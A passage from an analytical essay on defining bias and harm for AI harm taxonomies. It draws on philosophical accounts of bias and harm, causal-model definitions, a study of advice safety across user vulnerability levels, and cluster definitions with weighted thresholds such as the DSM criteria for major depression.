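They define unfair discrimination as denying somebody a good, or assigning an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. This excludes the spam filter and includes the résumé filter. The party guest is a harder case because the chatbot stereotyped her but denied her nothing. The developer and the critic were already arguing about whether a stereotype in a conversation is an "undesirable outcome." A drafter who wants to include such cases could amend the definition to cover demeaning or stereotyped portrayals. The amended definition would still contain the words "unreasonable or inappropriate," and most of the disagreement about bias is about those words.

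### The symmetry definition

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* returns to a neutral definition of bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". This definition doesn't require bias to be unfair or systematic. A chatbot that was curt with one customer, once, for no reason, would count as biased on that occasion because it violated the standard of treating like customers alike. Preferences also count as biases, since preferring one thing to another means treating them differently. The paper accepts this consequence and argues that a system without any such asymmetry could not serve its users' aims.

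The paper identifies objectionable biases by looking for unacceptable inaccuracy, unfair allocation or departure from a valid ideal of reasoning. It warns that these are guides to argument, not a one-step criterion. A drafter who adopted this scheme for a harm category would have one criterion for bias and three alternative grounds for calling a bias harmful, each of which requires a judgement about what is acceptable.

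The paper attributes its definition to the philosopher Thomas Kelly, but Kelly writes only that paradigm cases of bias *typically* involve violations of symmetry. His main account uses a different criterion.

### Kelly's norm-theoretic account

In ordinary speech, we call people, committees, coins, samples, news channels, admissions procedures, beliefs, verdicts, historical narratives and algorithms biased. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, argues that all of these can really be biased, and that no one type is always more basic than the rest. For example, an unbiased process can produce a biased outcome, and a biased process can produce an unbiased one.

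In all of them, to a first approximation, a bias "involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". Kelly explains the idea with three archers. The first is skilled and usually hits the target, the second misses in all directions, and the third has a hitch in his form and regularly misses low and to the left. A biased person is like the third archer, who is disposed to miss in that direction even when he isn't shooting.

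"Systematic" here means "not random", and does not imply a plan. Kelly uses "genuine norm" to mean a norm that people have good reason to follow, whether or not they do. Departing from what is usual or what a society expects is therefore not enough for bias. A family with eight children is not biased for being unusually large, and a couple who share the housework equally are not biased even where custom leaves it to women. Some genuine norms concern accuracy, while others concern rational choice, morality or justice. The statistician's bias is the special case in which the norm is accurate estimation.

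The account covers both the archer and the bigot, which the statistical definition cannot do. It also explains why one person can be biased in one role and unbiased in another. Kelly imagines someone who saw the defendant commit the crime and is therefore convinced of his guilt before the trial. She would be a biased juror but an unbiased witness, since the norms for the two roles differ. Similarly, a poll of Louisiana residents is biased as a measure of the president's national support but may be unbiased as a measure of his support in Louisiana. A definition of chatbot bias would have to specify what the chatbot is supposed to do.

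Kelly offers this criterion for the *pejorative* sense of "bias", in which the word is a criticism. He also recognises a *non-pejorative* sense. A coin, unlike a judge, is not subject to genuine norms, and calling it biased is not a criticism. Nor are cognitive scientists criticising people when they speak of "inductive biases", the leanings people need to learn from experience. Kelly connects the two senses through symmetry, since a biased coin favours heads over tails much as a biased judge favours the prosecution over the defence.

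He doesn't conclude that people should always treat like cases alike. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) recounts his use of Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay and would starve if it treated them exactly alike.

### The long-division problem

A pupil who always forgets to write a zero in the middle of an answer will work out 612 ÷ 6 as 12 instead of 102. The pupil systematically departs from the rules of arithmetic, and the answer is too low each time. This looks like bias under Kelly's criterion, but nobody would call the pupil biased. Kelly himself raises systematic mistakes in long division and systematic mispronunciation as apparent counterexamples. Johnson gives the case of someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle".

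A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that errors of logic need not be biases. Some people regularly reason that if it has rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it has rained. This argument is invalid, but making it does not make them biased.

The review also describes a basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul on the wrong player, equally often for both teams. When a defender steps sideways into the path of the player with the ball and they collide, the rules make it the defender's foul, but this referee calls it on the player with the ball. The reviewer considers him incompetent and not biased, although he departs from the rules in a regular pattern. Kelly also discusses an incompetent referee, but that referee makes random calls and so poses no difficulty for the account.

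The referee is a weaker counterexample than the pupil because all his mistakes favour defenders. The coach of a team that relies on driving at the basket could fairly complain of a bias towards defence. Whether the referee treats like cases alike depends on whether we compare teams or roles. Under the symmetry definition, that choice depends on how we read "contextually relevant".

Kelly takes the long-division case seriously. He replies that he is offering an explication of bias, not necessary and sufficient conditions for the word's use. The term comes from Rudolf Carnap, who held that a good explication should be similar to the old notion, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap's example was "fish". Zoologists were right to replace the everyday notion, which had included whales, with a narrower one that supported more general laws. Kelly says an explication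 may likewise depart "at the margins" from ordinary usage if it captures what is theoretically important.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects this reply, judging that to count every habitual error of logic as bias is a serious departure from usage. The review also considers whether Kelly could treat the rules of logic like the standard for a fair coin, so that breaking them would be bias only in the non-pejorative sense. But people criticise invalid arguments, and Kelly uses negative evaluation to separate the two senses.

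Who is right depends partly on what the explication is for, which Johnson treats as the test of any explication. Kelly wants a theory that explains, among other things, why people accuse each other of bias and overlook their own. For that purpose, classifying a few schoolroom errors oddly may be acceptable. It is a much bigger problem for somebody counting chatbot failures, because language models can repeat mistakes of arithmetic and logic on a large scale. If each repeated mistake counted as bias, the total would largely measure competence, but readers would take it for a measure of prejudice.

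A drafter could respond by limiting the definition to departures from norms on how to treat or portray people, and requiring that those departures fall unequally on different groups. This excludes the pupil, the referee and Kelly's "unbiased jerk", who is disrespectful to everybody alike. It also excludes mispronunciation, unless a voice assistant mispronounces Nigerian names more often than English ones, which many people would call biased. The biased coin is excluded too, but it doesn't belong in a list of harms anyway.

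The narrower wording also has a counterexample. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards its maker's products could treat all customers alike and still be biased in the ordinary sense. Adding "or products" to the definition would cover this case, but the drafter would then have to decide whether a chatbot is biased if it favours one country's cuisine, one programming language or one school of economics.

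### Whether bias can be neutral

Kelly needs the non-pejorative sense of "bias" to account for biased coins. A biased coin involves no violation of a genuine norm, so without that sense it would be a counterexample to his main account. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that distinguishing the pejorative and non-pejorative senses does not protect the account as Kelly intends, and that philosophers should be suspicious of the idea of a non-pejorative sense.

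Louise Antony takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), she grants that people generally use "bias" for something bad, but holds that the word fundamentally means a bent or tendency, and that bias in this neutral sense is indispensable to human life. Johnson's own functional account is also neutral. It starts from the fact that evidence always leaves several conclusions open, and defines bias by its function, which is to steer a thinker or a machine towards one of them. For example, a drawing of shaded circles could show bumps or hollows, but people usually see one or the other because their visual system assumes that light comes from above.

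Kelly replies to both critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). He responds to Berker by denying that every non-evaluative use of the word "bias" is a misuse, and to Johnson by arguing that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as responses to evidence that leaves the answer open.

Kelly has a stronger case than Berker about how the word "bias" is used, since statisticians have long called estimators biased without criticizing anyone, and it would be odd to say that they had all misused the term. This does not show that the neutral and critical uses have a common core. The drafter of a harm taxonomy can leave that question open and stipulate that a case must be a fault to count as bias. The stipulation belongs in the definition itself, because engineers who read "bias" in their technical sense would otherwise apply it to the inductive biases that every learning system needs.

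### Which norm?

Suppose everybody accepts Kelly's criterion. They can still disagree about the party guest, because they may disagree about which norm governs the chatbot's answer.

| Norm for the answer | Does always picking the woman depart from it? |
|---|---|
| Give the more probable answer | No, since most nurses are women |
| Say so when the evidence does not settle the question | Yes, since sex and clothing do not settle who is the nurse |
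| Do not infer a person's job from their sex | Yes |
| Recognise male and female nurses equally often | Yes, since it misses every male nurse |

Agreeing on the criterion can clarify what a dispute about bias is about. Public Discourse's review of the book notes that the account separates the questions people may be arguing about, which are whether the alleged bias is systematic, whether the norm is real, and whether anyone has violated it. Once the norm is fixed, an evaluator can collect enough outputs to determine whether the chatbot violates it and whether it does so systematically. People who disagreed about whether the chatbot was biased may find that they agree about every output and disagree only about whether a chatbot should assume whatever is most likely.

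The account also predicts that disputes about bias will continue. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly uses it to explain why people accused of bias so often make the same accusation in return. Each side measures the other against its own norms and finds a systematic departure. The word "genuine" cannot settle the dispute, since each side believes its own norms are the genuine ones. It also doesn't help raters, who cannot look up which norms are genuine. "Unfairly" in Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition has the same weakness.

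*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) argues that the dominant accounts of algorithmic bias assume some form of egalitarianism about justice, and also that any action which contributes causally to an unjust situation is wrong. Reasonable people reject both assumptions. Calling an algorithm biased in a policy setting means demanding that somebody correct it, compensate its victims or restrict its use, and the paper holds that such demands need a justification that the public at large can accept. It concludes that it is wrong to call an algorithm biased on the basis of those assumptions in such settings, and proposes a conception of bias meant to be one that the public can accept.

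This is a fair warning to a standards body that presents a contested view of justice as a technical definition. But a drafter who falls back on accuracy also takes a side, because grading the party guess only by its probability assumes that a person's sex is acceptable evidence about her job. Even in research on cognitive biases, where the standards look least controversial, psychologists can identify a bias only by assuming a standard that human judgement fails to meet, as Tom Stafford observes in *good bias*. He adds that many of the original studies took that standard from logic or probability theory.

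Kelly's criterion therefore works better as a template than as a finished definition. The drafter can replace "genuine norm" with a particular norm, as in "a response is biased if it belongs to a pattern of inferring people's occupations from their sex". Raters can apply that definition, and critics can see exactly what they are rejecting. The drafter also needs to specify which group-fairness criteria apply, since they often conflict and a system may be unable to satisfy them all. The drawback is that a general category of bias will need many such norms, and the single criterion may do little more than group them.

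### When a criterion has been stretched too far

Any definition survives its counterexamples if the drafter keeps adjusting it, so survival alone is weak evidence that the definition is good. Some adjustments suggest that the cases do not share the feature the drafter is looking for:

- The criterion has turned into a list of alternatives. Hagendorff and Fabi, whose definition *AI Biases as Asymmetries* criticises, proposed as a common denominator that every bias is a distortion, a tendency towards a value, a presetting, a deviation from a standard or a reduction of variety. As the paper replies, these need not occur together. A noisy process, for instance, can distort without tending towards any particular value.
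- The key word changes its meaning from case to case. In the 2024 preprint of *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, a system that treats men and women differently breaks a symmetry between two groups, whereas one that gets a fact wrong breaks a symmetry between the system and the world. "Symmetry" means equal treatment in the former case and accuracy in the latter.
- Almost nothing fails the test. The slogan of the functional account is that "bias exists anywhere induction does", which may suit a theory of the mind. A benchmark built on it would have to report that every language model is biased.
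- Two raters agree on all the facts and on the wording, and still give opposite labels. One word, such as "unfair" or "relevant", is then doing most of the work, and the rest of the definition has little effect on the result.
- The departures from usage reach the clear cases. A drafter can defend an odd ruling on a borderline output as the price of exactness, but not a definition that lets through the résumé filter.

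A single criterion may work for one product or one kind of harm, where the drafter can name the norm. Some people have stopped looking for a single criterion for wider use. Combatting Bias, a Dutch research project on datasets, interviewed dataset creators, researchers and practitioners, and found that they used "bias" as shorthand for related concerns about power, inequality, representation and gaps in the record. The project is now developing a vocabulary that maps these concerns and how they connect.

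## Defining harm to users: worse off than what?

Single-criterion definitions of bias kept running into words such as "unfairly" and "genuine", which people apply differently. The leading definition of harm contains no such word. According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it. If *W* is the person's well-being, an event *e* is harmful when

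*W*(without *e*) > *W*(with *e*).

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, takes "without *e*" to mean the closest possible world in which *e* does not happen, which is roughly how things would have gone with as little else changed as possible. This account easily covers ordinary harms such as a broken leg or a stolen wallet. It also explains why even a painless death is usually harmful, since the person loses the life they would have had.

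Suppose a user with back pain asks a chatbot for an exercise. The chatbot recommends an unsuitable one, which slows her recovery, and a month later her well-being is 60 on a scale of 100. If the chatbot had refused to answer, she would have found the same exercise on a website and also reached 60. If it had given a good answer, she would have reached 80.

| Compared with | Her well-being in that case | Loss from the bad advice |
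|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses, and she finds the same exercise elsewhere | 60 | 0 |
| She gets no advice from anyone | 70 | 10 |
| The chatbot recommends a suitable exercise | 80 | 20 |
| Her state before she asked | 55 | None: she has gained 5 |

Each of the first three rows describes a way the bad advice might not have happened, so the inequality gives three answers. Picking the closest alternative doesn't help much, because it may be a good answer for a chatbot that nearly always answers such questions well and a refusal for a very cautious one. The same bad advice would then count as harmful only if it came from the first chatbot.

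The choice of baseline also determines whether a refusal can be harmful. If the baseline is a refusal, refusing never harms anyone, because it leaves the user at the baseline. If the baseline is a good answer, refusing puts this user 20 points below it.

### Pre-emption and failure to benefit

The first row of the table is a case of *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces a bad outcome before another cause that would have produced it anyway. In an example from Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case where the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. The Joker could have left him alone but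 wouldn't have, so the account implies that spraying one eye did Batman no harm either.

The other standard objection is that the account does not distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him. It also implies that a chatbot that gave a good answer harmed the user if it would otherwise have given an excellent one.

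Johansson and Risberg add a problem about mere signs of harm. In their example, an all-knowing being believes that Robin is in pain, and would have lacked this belief only if Robin had felt no pain. Robin would therefore have been better off if the being had lacked the belief, even though the belief did nothing to him. A chatbot's distress alert could raise the same problem if it would have failed to go off only if the user had felt fine.

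Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) responds to five objections to the counterfactual comparative account, including these two. Hanna also defends the account against both, but De Villiers-Botha argues in *Harm* (2018) that his defence fails. In her view, both problems arise because people judge harm using assumptions about well-being that the account leaves out.

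Other philosophers restrict the comparison. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, proposes that each situation raises a question about what is good for the person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to it. Alastair Norcross holds that the right comparison depends on the context. *Some Acts Really Harm* replies that some acts are harmful without any such qualification, and Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that appealing to context does not save that account. Drafters don't have to wait for philosophers to settle this, because they can specify in the definition which alternative to compare against.

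*What it means for an event to harm* distinguishes harm overall from harm in some respect, and the definition should also state which of the two it means. A painkiller that stops a migraine but causes mild nausea harms the patient in one respect and benefits her overall. A category that covered every harm in some respect would include a lot of good medical advice.

### Other accounts, and doing without one

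On *non-comparative* accounts, harm depends only on whether the person is badly off, so there is no baseline to choose. On one version, harming people means causing them pain, discomfort, disease, disability or death. The tear gas counts as harm on this version, since Batman's eye hurts whatever else the Joker might have done. But a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings surely harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

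A *temporal* account compares people with how they were before. It explains the lottery case but fails when the earlier state was also bad. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who drugs her son while he is recovering from a long illness, so that some of his symptoms become permanent. He is no worse off than before, yet she has plainly harmed him. The case of the user with back pain is similar, because the bad exercise held back a recovery that was already under way.

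Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, combines the two, so that someone is harmed if they are badly off or worse off than before. Each half covers cases that the other misses. For example, Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, describes a child born with a painful condition because of a drug his mother took before she became pregnant. He is badly off, though he was never better off. Critics object that, under the hybrid account, the mere end of a temporary benefit counts as harm but death does not. Unruh defends the account against both objections. The back-pain case would still not count as harm under this account unless a well-being of 60 counted as badly off.

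The hybrid account is a very small cluster definition with two features, either of which is enough. Johansson and Risberg return to a single criterion, that an event harms somebody if it adversely affects their well-being. They show that this gives plausible verdicts in all the cases above, but it does so because readers already have a sense of what "adversely affects" means. Johansson and Risberg concede that their account may be less illuminating than its rivals. Two raters who disagreed about whether the chatbot harmed the user would probably also disagree about whether it adversely affected her well-being.

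Bradley concludes from these failures that philosophers should replace the notion of harm, which he calls a "Frankensteinian jumble", with better-behaved notions. A taxonomy could partly do this by replacing "harm to users" with categories such as physical injury, financial loss and lasting distress. These labels would be more informative, but "financial loss" also needs a baseline. Drafters also cannot always avoid the word "harm", since the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

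### Two formal definitions

In 2022, two groups of researchers tried to define harm precisely enough for use in AI systems. Both used causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. Researchers can use these models to calculate what would have happened if a system had acted differently.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a *default action* that the person asking the question has to specify. If *U* is the user's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them, the harm of an action is the expected value of

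max(0, *U*(default action) − *U*(actual action)).

Taking the maximum stops gains for some people from cancelling losses for others. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive.

The patients who die after treatment 1 would all have died untreated, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered on their own, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would have died, so its benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1. The net gain is 0.3 for both, so the treatments have the same survival rate even though only treatment 2 does harm. Similarly, two medical chatbots could leave the same number of users healthy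 even though only one of them made anyone ill.

Richens and colleagues handle failure to benefit by choosing a suitable default. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is that she keeps her golf clubs, and keeping them does no harm. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over. They handle pre-emption by counting only the action's direct effect. When Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have, they ask how Bob would have fared if Alice had not robbed him and Eve had still stayed away. In the back-pain case with refusal as the default, the total harm is 0, but the direct harm is 10 because it leaves out the user's search for the same advice elsewhere.

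The formula doesn't determine which of these figures to use. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead because that is the only way to stop Eve from torturing him to death. They use the direct effect to judge that the theft harms Bob, and the total effect to judge that the shot does not. They defend leaving this choice open by comparing it to a drug trial, where researchers must also choose what to compare the drug with.

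Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead, which is a level of well-being and not an action. An action harms somebody if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse for them than the default;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their definition of causation lets them change the action while holding other actual facts fixed. Batman's heart attack caused his death because he would have lived without it, if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Similarly, the bad exercise harmed the user if the default is 70 or 80, but not if it is 60.

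The default can vary with local expectations. For example, receiving no tip puts a waiter below the default in America, but not in a European country where nobody expects tips. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default, and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

They also define *strict* harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse than what happened. Suppose a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him slightly. The manufacturer can say that this harmed Bob but not strictly, since doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. Adding the alert to the model as a third option makes the harm strict. Under this definition, Bob and the manufacturer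 disagree about whether the alert was a real option, which the definition does not settle.

| Problem case | Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Harm, if one counts only the direct effect | Harm, because the second cause stays inactive in the comparison |
| Failure to benefit | No harm, if the default is to withhold the gift | No harm, if the default is not to have the gift |
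| Preventing something worse | Depends on whether one counts the direct or the total effect | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Theft, after which a colleague repays the victim | Harm, if one counts only the direct effect | No harm, if the victim is back at the default |

The last row comes from Richens and colleagues, who object that the colleague's generosity should not cancel what the thief did. Beckers and colleagues raise their own objection with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that "no treatment" would be the natural choice here.

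Both groups deal with pre-emption better than the simple inequality does, but both still require a choice of baseline. This is a manageable drawback for a taxonomy, because the drafter can set and publish one baseline for each category. For medical advice, a sensible baseline is what a competent professional would have told the user. People can still argue about what counts as competent, but medicine has guidelines for that.

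### What the chatbot did and what happened to the user

All these accounts define harm by what happens to a person, but a benchmark collects only what a chatbot writes. Taxonomies often use the word "harm" for both. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate the two using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between several things people do when they speak. A speaker who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters some words (the *locutionary* act) and makes a request (the *illocutionary* act). If somebody then passes the salt, that is a *perlocutionary* effect.

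Corvi and colleagues classify harms as perlocutionary effects, and stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups as illocutionary acts, which are things the system does. They then re-sort three earlier taxonomies. The first, by Chien and Danks, lists only effects, such as stress and changes in how people understand their own identity. The second, by Blodgett, mixes effects and acts. It includes erasure, which an evaluator can look for in a text, and reduced participation in public debate, which researchers could measure only by studying people's behaviour over time. The third, by Katzman and colleagues, includes treating social groups as natural and fixed, which Corvi and colleagues reclassify as a consequence of stereotyping and similar acts.

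One kind of effect is harder to separate from the system's behaviour. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy as soon as a system produces it. This seems to imply that a stereotype does harm even if nobody reads it. If so, the behaviour and the effect are the same thing, and an evaluator who has found the stereotype has nothing further to check.

The distinction is still useful for advice. Recommending the exercise was an act, and the slow recovery was its effect. AILuminate's category for specialized advice covers only the act, whereas MIT's incident tracker starts from effects. Their counts are therefore not comparable, even if both use the heading "harm". Taxonomies also often describe similar harms in different words, according to *Eliciting Discrimination Risks in Algorithmic Systems* (Marchiori Manerba, 2024), which warns that developers may pick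 whichever list suits their product best.

A drafter who has only text to work with can define a behaviour by its likely effect, as in "A response is unsafe advice if a typical user who followed it would probably end up worse off than with a competent professional's advice." This wording specifies the behaviour, the effect and the baseline, but the term "typical user" is its weak point.

### The same answer for different users

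In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety rating depends on who receives the advice. They define *user welfare safety* as how safe advice is for a particular user who acts on it, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities.

They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance and used language models to turn them into general questions anybody might ask. Each field had four themes, such as managing debt, with six questions per theme. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The profiles covered 14 factors, and the most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

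GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It considered how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated each answer twice, once without a user profile and once with one.

Without a profile, the average rating was about 5, or "safe". With a high-vulnerability user's profile, it fell to 3, "somewhat unsafe", for all three chatbots and both fields. For medium-vulnerability users, the health ratings fell by about one point and the finance ratings hardly changed. Ratings for low-vulnerability users were 5 to 6, so the judge was not simply stricter whenever it had more information.

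Users often mention their circumstances, so in a second experiment Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question to let the chatbots adapt their answers. They chose the facts either by how relevant professionals thought they were or by how likely ordinary users said they would be to mention them. The two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, the top five had an average of 4.5 facts in common. Even with five facts, the rating for high-vulnerability users rose only from 3 to almost 4, about one point below the rating the judge gave without a profile.

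The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, and they used only three profiles per vulnerability level in each theme. Models released since the study may also adapt better to what users tell them. But the point hardly depends on the figures. Advice to put spare cash into an index fund is reasonable for someone with six months' savings and dangerous for someone who will need the money for rent.

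The ratings also lack a stated baseline. A 3 means the answer is risky for this user, but it does not show that she would have been better off without the chatbot. Kempermann and colleagues note that vulnerable people often face barriers to professional help, so a refusal might leave some of them with worse advice or none. A developer who responded to the low scores by making the chatbot refuse more questions could improve the ratings but leave these users worse off.

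The definition of unsafe advice could therefore replace "a typical user" with "a user in the circumstances described", and evaluators could test each question with several user profiles. They would have to report results by group, because an average over all users would hide the drop for the most vulnerable users.

### Risks the user accepts

Some users want to take a risk. Richens and colleagues imagine Alice, who has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

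An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant never makes the clever trade. It treats market fluctuations as though it had caused them, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels Alice's investment. The third assistant avoids harm, which it measures by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if it had left the investment alone. If it gives harm enough weight, it makes the trade and leaves Alice with the risk she chose.

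Choosing the user's own plan as the baseline respects her decisions better than minimizing risk does, but it doesn't handle cases where she asks the assistant to increase her risk. If Alice understands the odds, tells the assistant to multiply her investment by 20, and loses $2,000, she is worse off than if it had left the investment alone. By the formula, the assistant has harmed her, though many people would say it did nothing wrong.

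It would be better to count a loss as harm even if the user accepted the risk, and to record consent separately, because consent is often hard to establish. A user accepts a risk only if she knows about it, and what she knows may come from the assistant itself. If the assistant had told Alice that she could lose "some of her money", she would have agreed to a much smaller risk than the one she ran. A general disclaimer of the kind AILuminate checks for has the same weakness, since a user with back pain can't learn from "consult a professional" that this exercise could slow her recovery. With separate entries for loss and consent, readers can exclude the accepted risks themselves and check how informed the consent was.

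### Harms the user does not notice

On the counterfactual account, a person can be harmed without noticing it. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but sometimes misses an operable tumour. A patient who dies as a result may never learn of the mistake. The family and the hospital both know that something went wrong, but they disagree about what to compare the death with. The family compares it with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

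Harm is harder to detect when the baseline itself is unfair. The Blog of the APA's *Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who warns that to someone who looks neutrally at inequality between the sexes, the harm "will not be perceptible as harm" and becomes just the way things are. Any default that comes from custom has this problem, as in the example of the tip. Suppose a careers chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. The advice may cost them nothing compared with what women in that job usually ask for, but it costs them money every year compared with what the chatbot tells the men to ask for.

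Whether the lower salary reduces a woman's well-being also depends on what well-being is. If she is happy with the offer, she has lost little if well-being is only how satisfied she feels, but a good deal if it includes her income and the choices it gives her. De Villiers-Botha argues that the counterfactual account only appears to be neutral between theories of well-being. A taxonomy can avoid part of the problem by listing the losses it counts, such as money, health and opportunities, whether or not the user feels them.

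User complaints would not reveal the harm in the salary advice, because each woman sees only her own conversation and the figure she received may look reasonable. An expert reviewing that conversation might also find nothing wrong. To detect the harm, an evaluator would have to ask the chatbot the same question as a man and as a woman and compare the salaries it suggests, which is also how one would test it for bias.

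## Writing a cluster definition: features, weights and thresholds

Unruh's hybrid account of harm has only two features to check. Most contested categories need more, so the drafter also has to decide how many features a case must have and whether some count for more than others. Philosophers of art have worked on the same problem because they kept finding counterexamples to their single-criterion definitions. For example, if art has to be beautiful, many deliberately ugly modern paintings are not art.

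### Gaut's conditions

Gaut (2000), in *'Art' as a Cluster Concept*, proposed ten properties that count towards something's being art. They include beauty, the expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, complex meaning, a high degree of skill, membership of an established art form and the intention to make art. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, set out Gaut's conditions for a cluster concept as follows:

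- anything with all the features is a member;
- some smaller sets of features are also enough;
- no single feature is necessary;
- a member must have at least one of the features.

Gaut defends the conditions with examples of art that lacks some of them. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* is not beautiful and Aesop's fables do not convey complex meanings, but both are art. Ancient Egyptian art lacks an individual point of view, intellectual challenge and the intention to make art, but has enough of the other properties to qualify.

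The second condition doesn't specify which smaller sets of features are enough, and Gaut accepts that this is partly indeterminate. That is acceptable in a theory of art, but a rater judging a chatbot's reply needs to know whether two features are enough.

### The threshold rule

To make the conditions usable, the drafter can give each feature a weight and set a threshold. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if a case has feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *wᵢ* be that feature's weight. The case belongs to the category if

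*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* ≥ *T*,

where *T* is the threshold. The political scientist Gary Goertz, in *Social Science Concepts* (2006), describes a range of definitions between two extremes, one that requires every feature and one that accepts any of them. If all *n* features have a weight of 1, the threshold alone fixes where a definition falls in this range.

| Rule | Threshold | Example |
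|---|---|---|
| All | *n* | Defamation in AILuminate: verifiably false, and likely to injure a living person's reputation |
| Any | 1 | The hybrid account of harm: badly off, or worse off than before |
| *m* of *n* | *m* | At least three of A, B, C and D |

With unequal weights, a cluster definition can combine sufficient or necessary features with others that are neither. A feature is sufficient if its weight reaches the threshold, and necessary if the weights of all the other features add up to less than the threshold. Suppose four features have weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1. With a threshold of 3, the first feature is sufficient, though a case can also qualify by having the other three. With a threshold of 4, the first feature is necessary because the others add up to only 3, and a case must also have at least one of the others to qualify.

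Gaut's conditions then become conditions on the weights and the threshold. The weights must add up to at least the threshold, they must still do so after any one feature is removed, and the threshold must be above zero.

The rule resembles a theory of how people sort things in everyday life. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, people asked to name a piece of furniture say "chair" more often than "lamp". Longworth and Scarantino describe theories of this kind as claiming that people compare a thing with a *prototype*, usually give more weight to typical features, and accept the thing as a member if its similarity score passes a threshold.

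A prototype theory calculates scores in much the same way as a cluster definition, but its score also measures how good an example something is. A harm taxonomy could publish the score along with the yes-or-no label, so that readers can separate replies that barely qualify from the clearest cases. The taxonomy should not base its weights on typicality, though. Insults may be more typical of hate speech than calls for murder, but that is no reason to give them more weight.

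### Major depression: five of nine

Psychiatrists have used threshold rules for decades. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists nine symptoms of a major depressive episode:

- depressed mood;
- loss of interest or pleasure;
- a change in weight or appetite;
- sleeping too little or too much;
- agitation or slowed movement;
- fatigue;
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt;
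- trouble concentrating or deciding;
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.

To meet the DSM-5 criteria for major depression, a patient must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest.

The number of ways to have five, six, seven, eight or nine of the nine symptoms is

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256.

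Of these combinations, 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 include only the other seven symptoms and neither core symptom. Subtracting them leaves 227, the figure in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*. A study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients found 170 of the 227.

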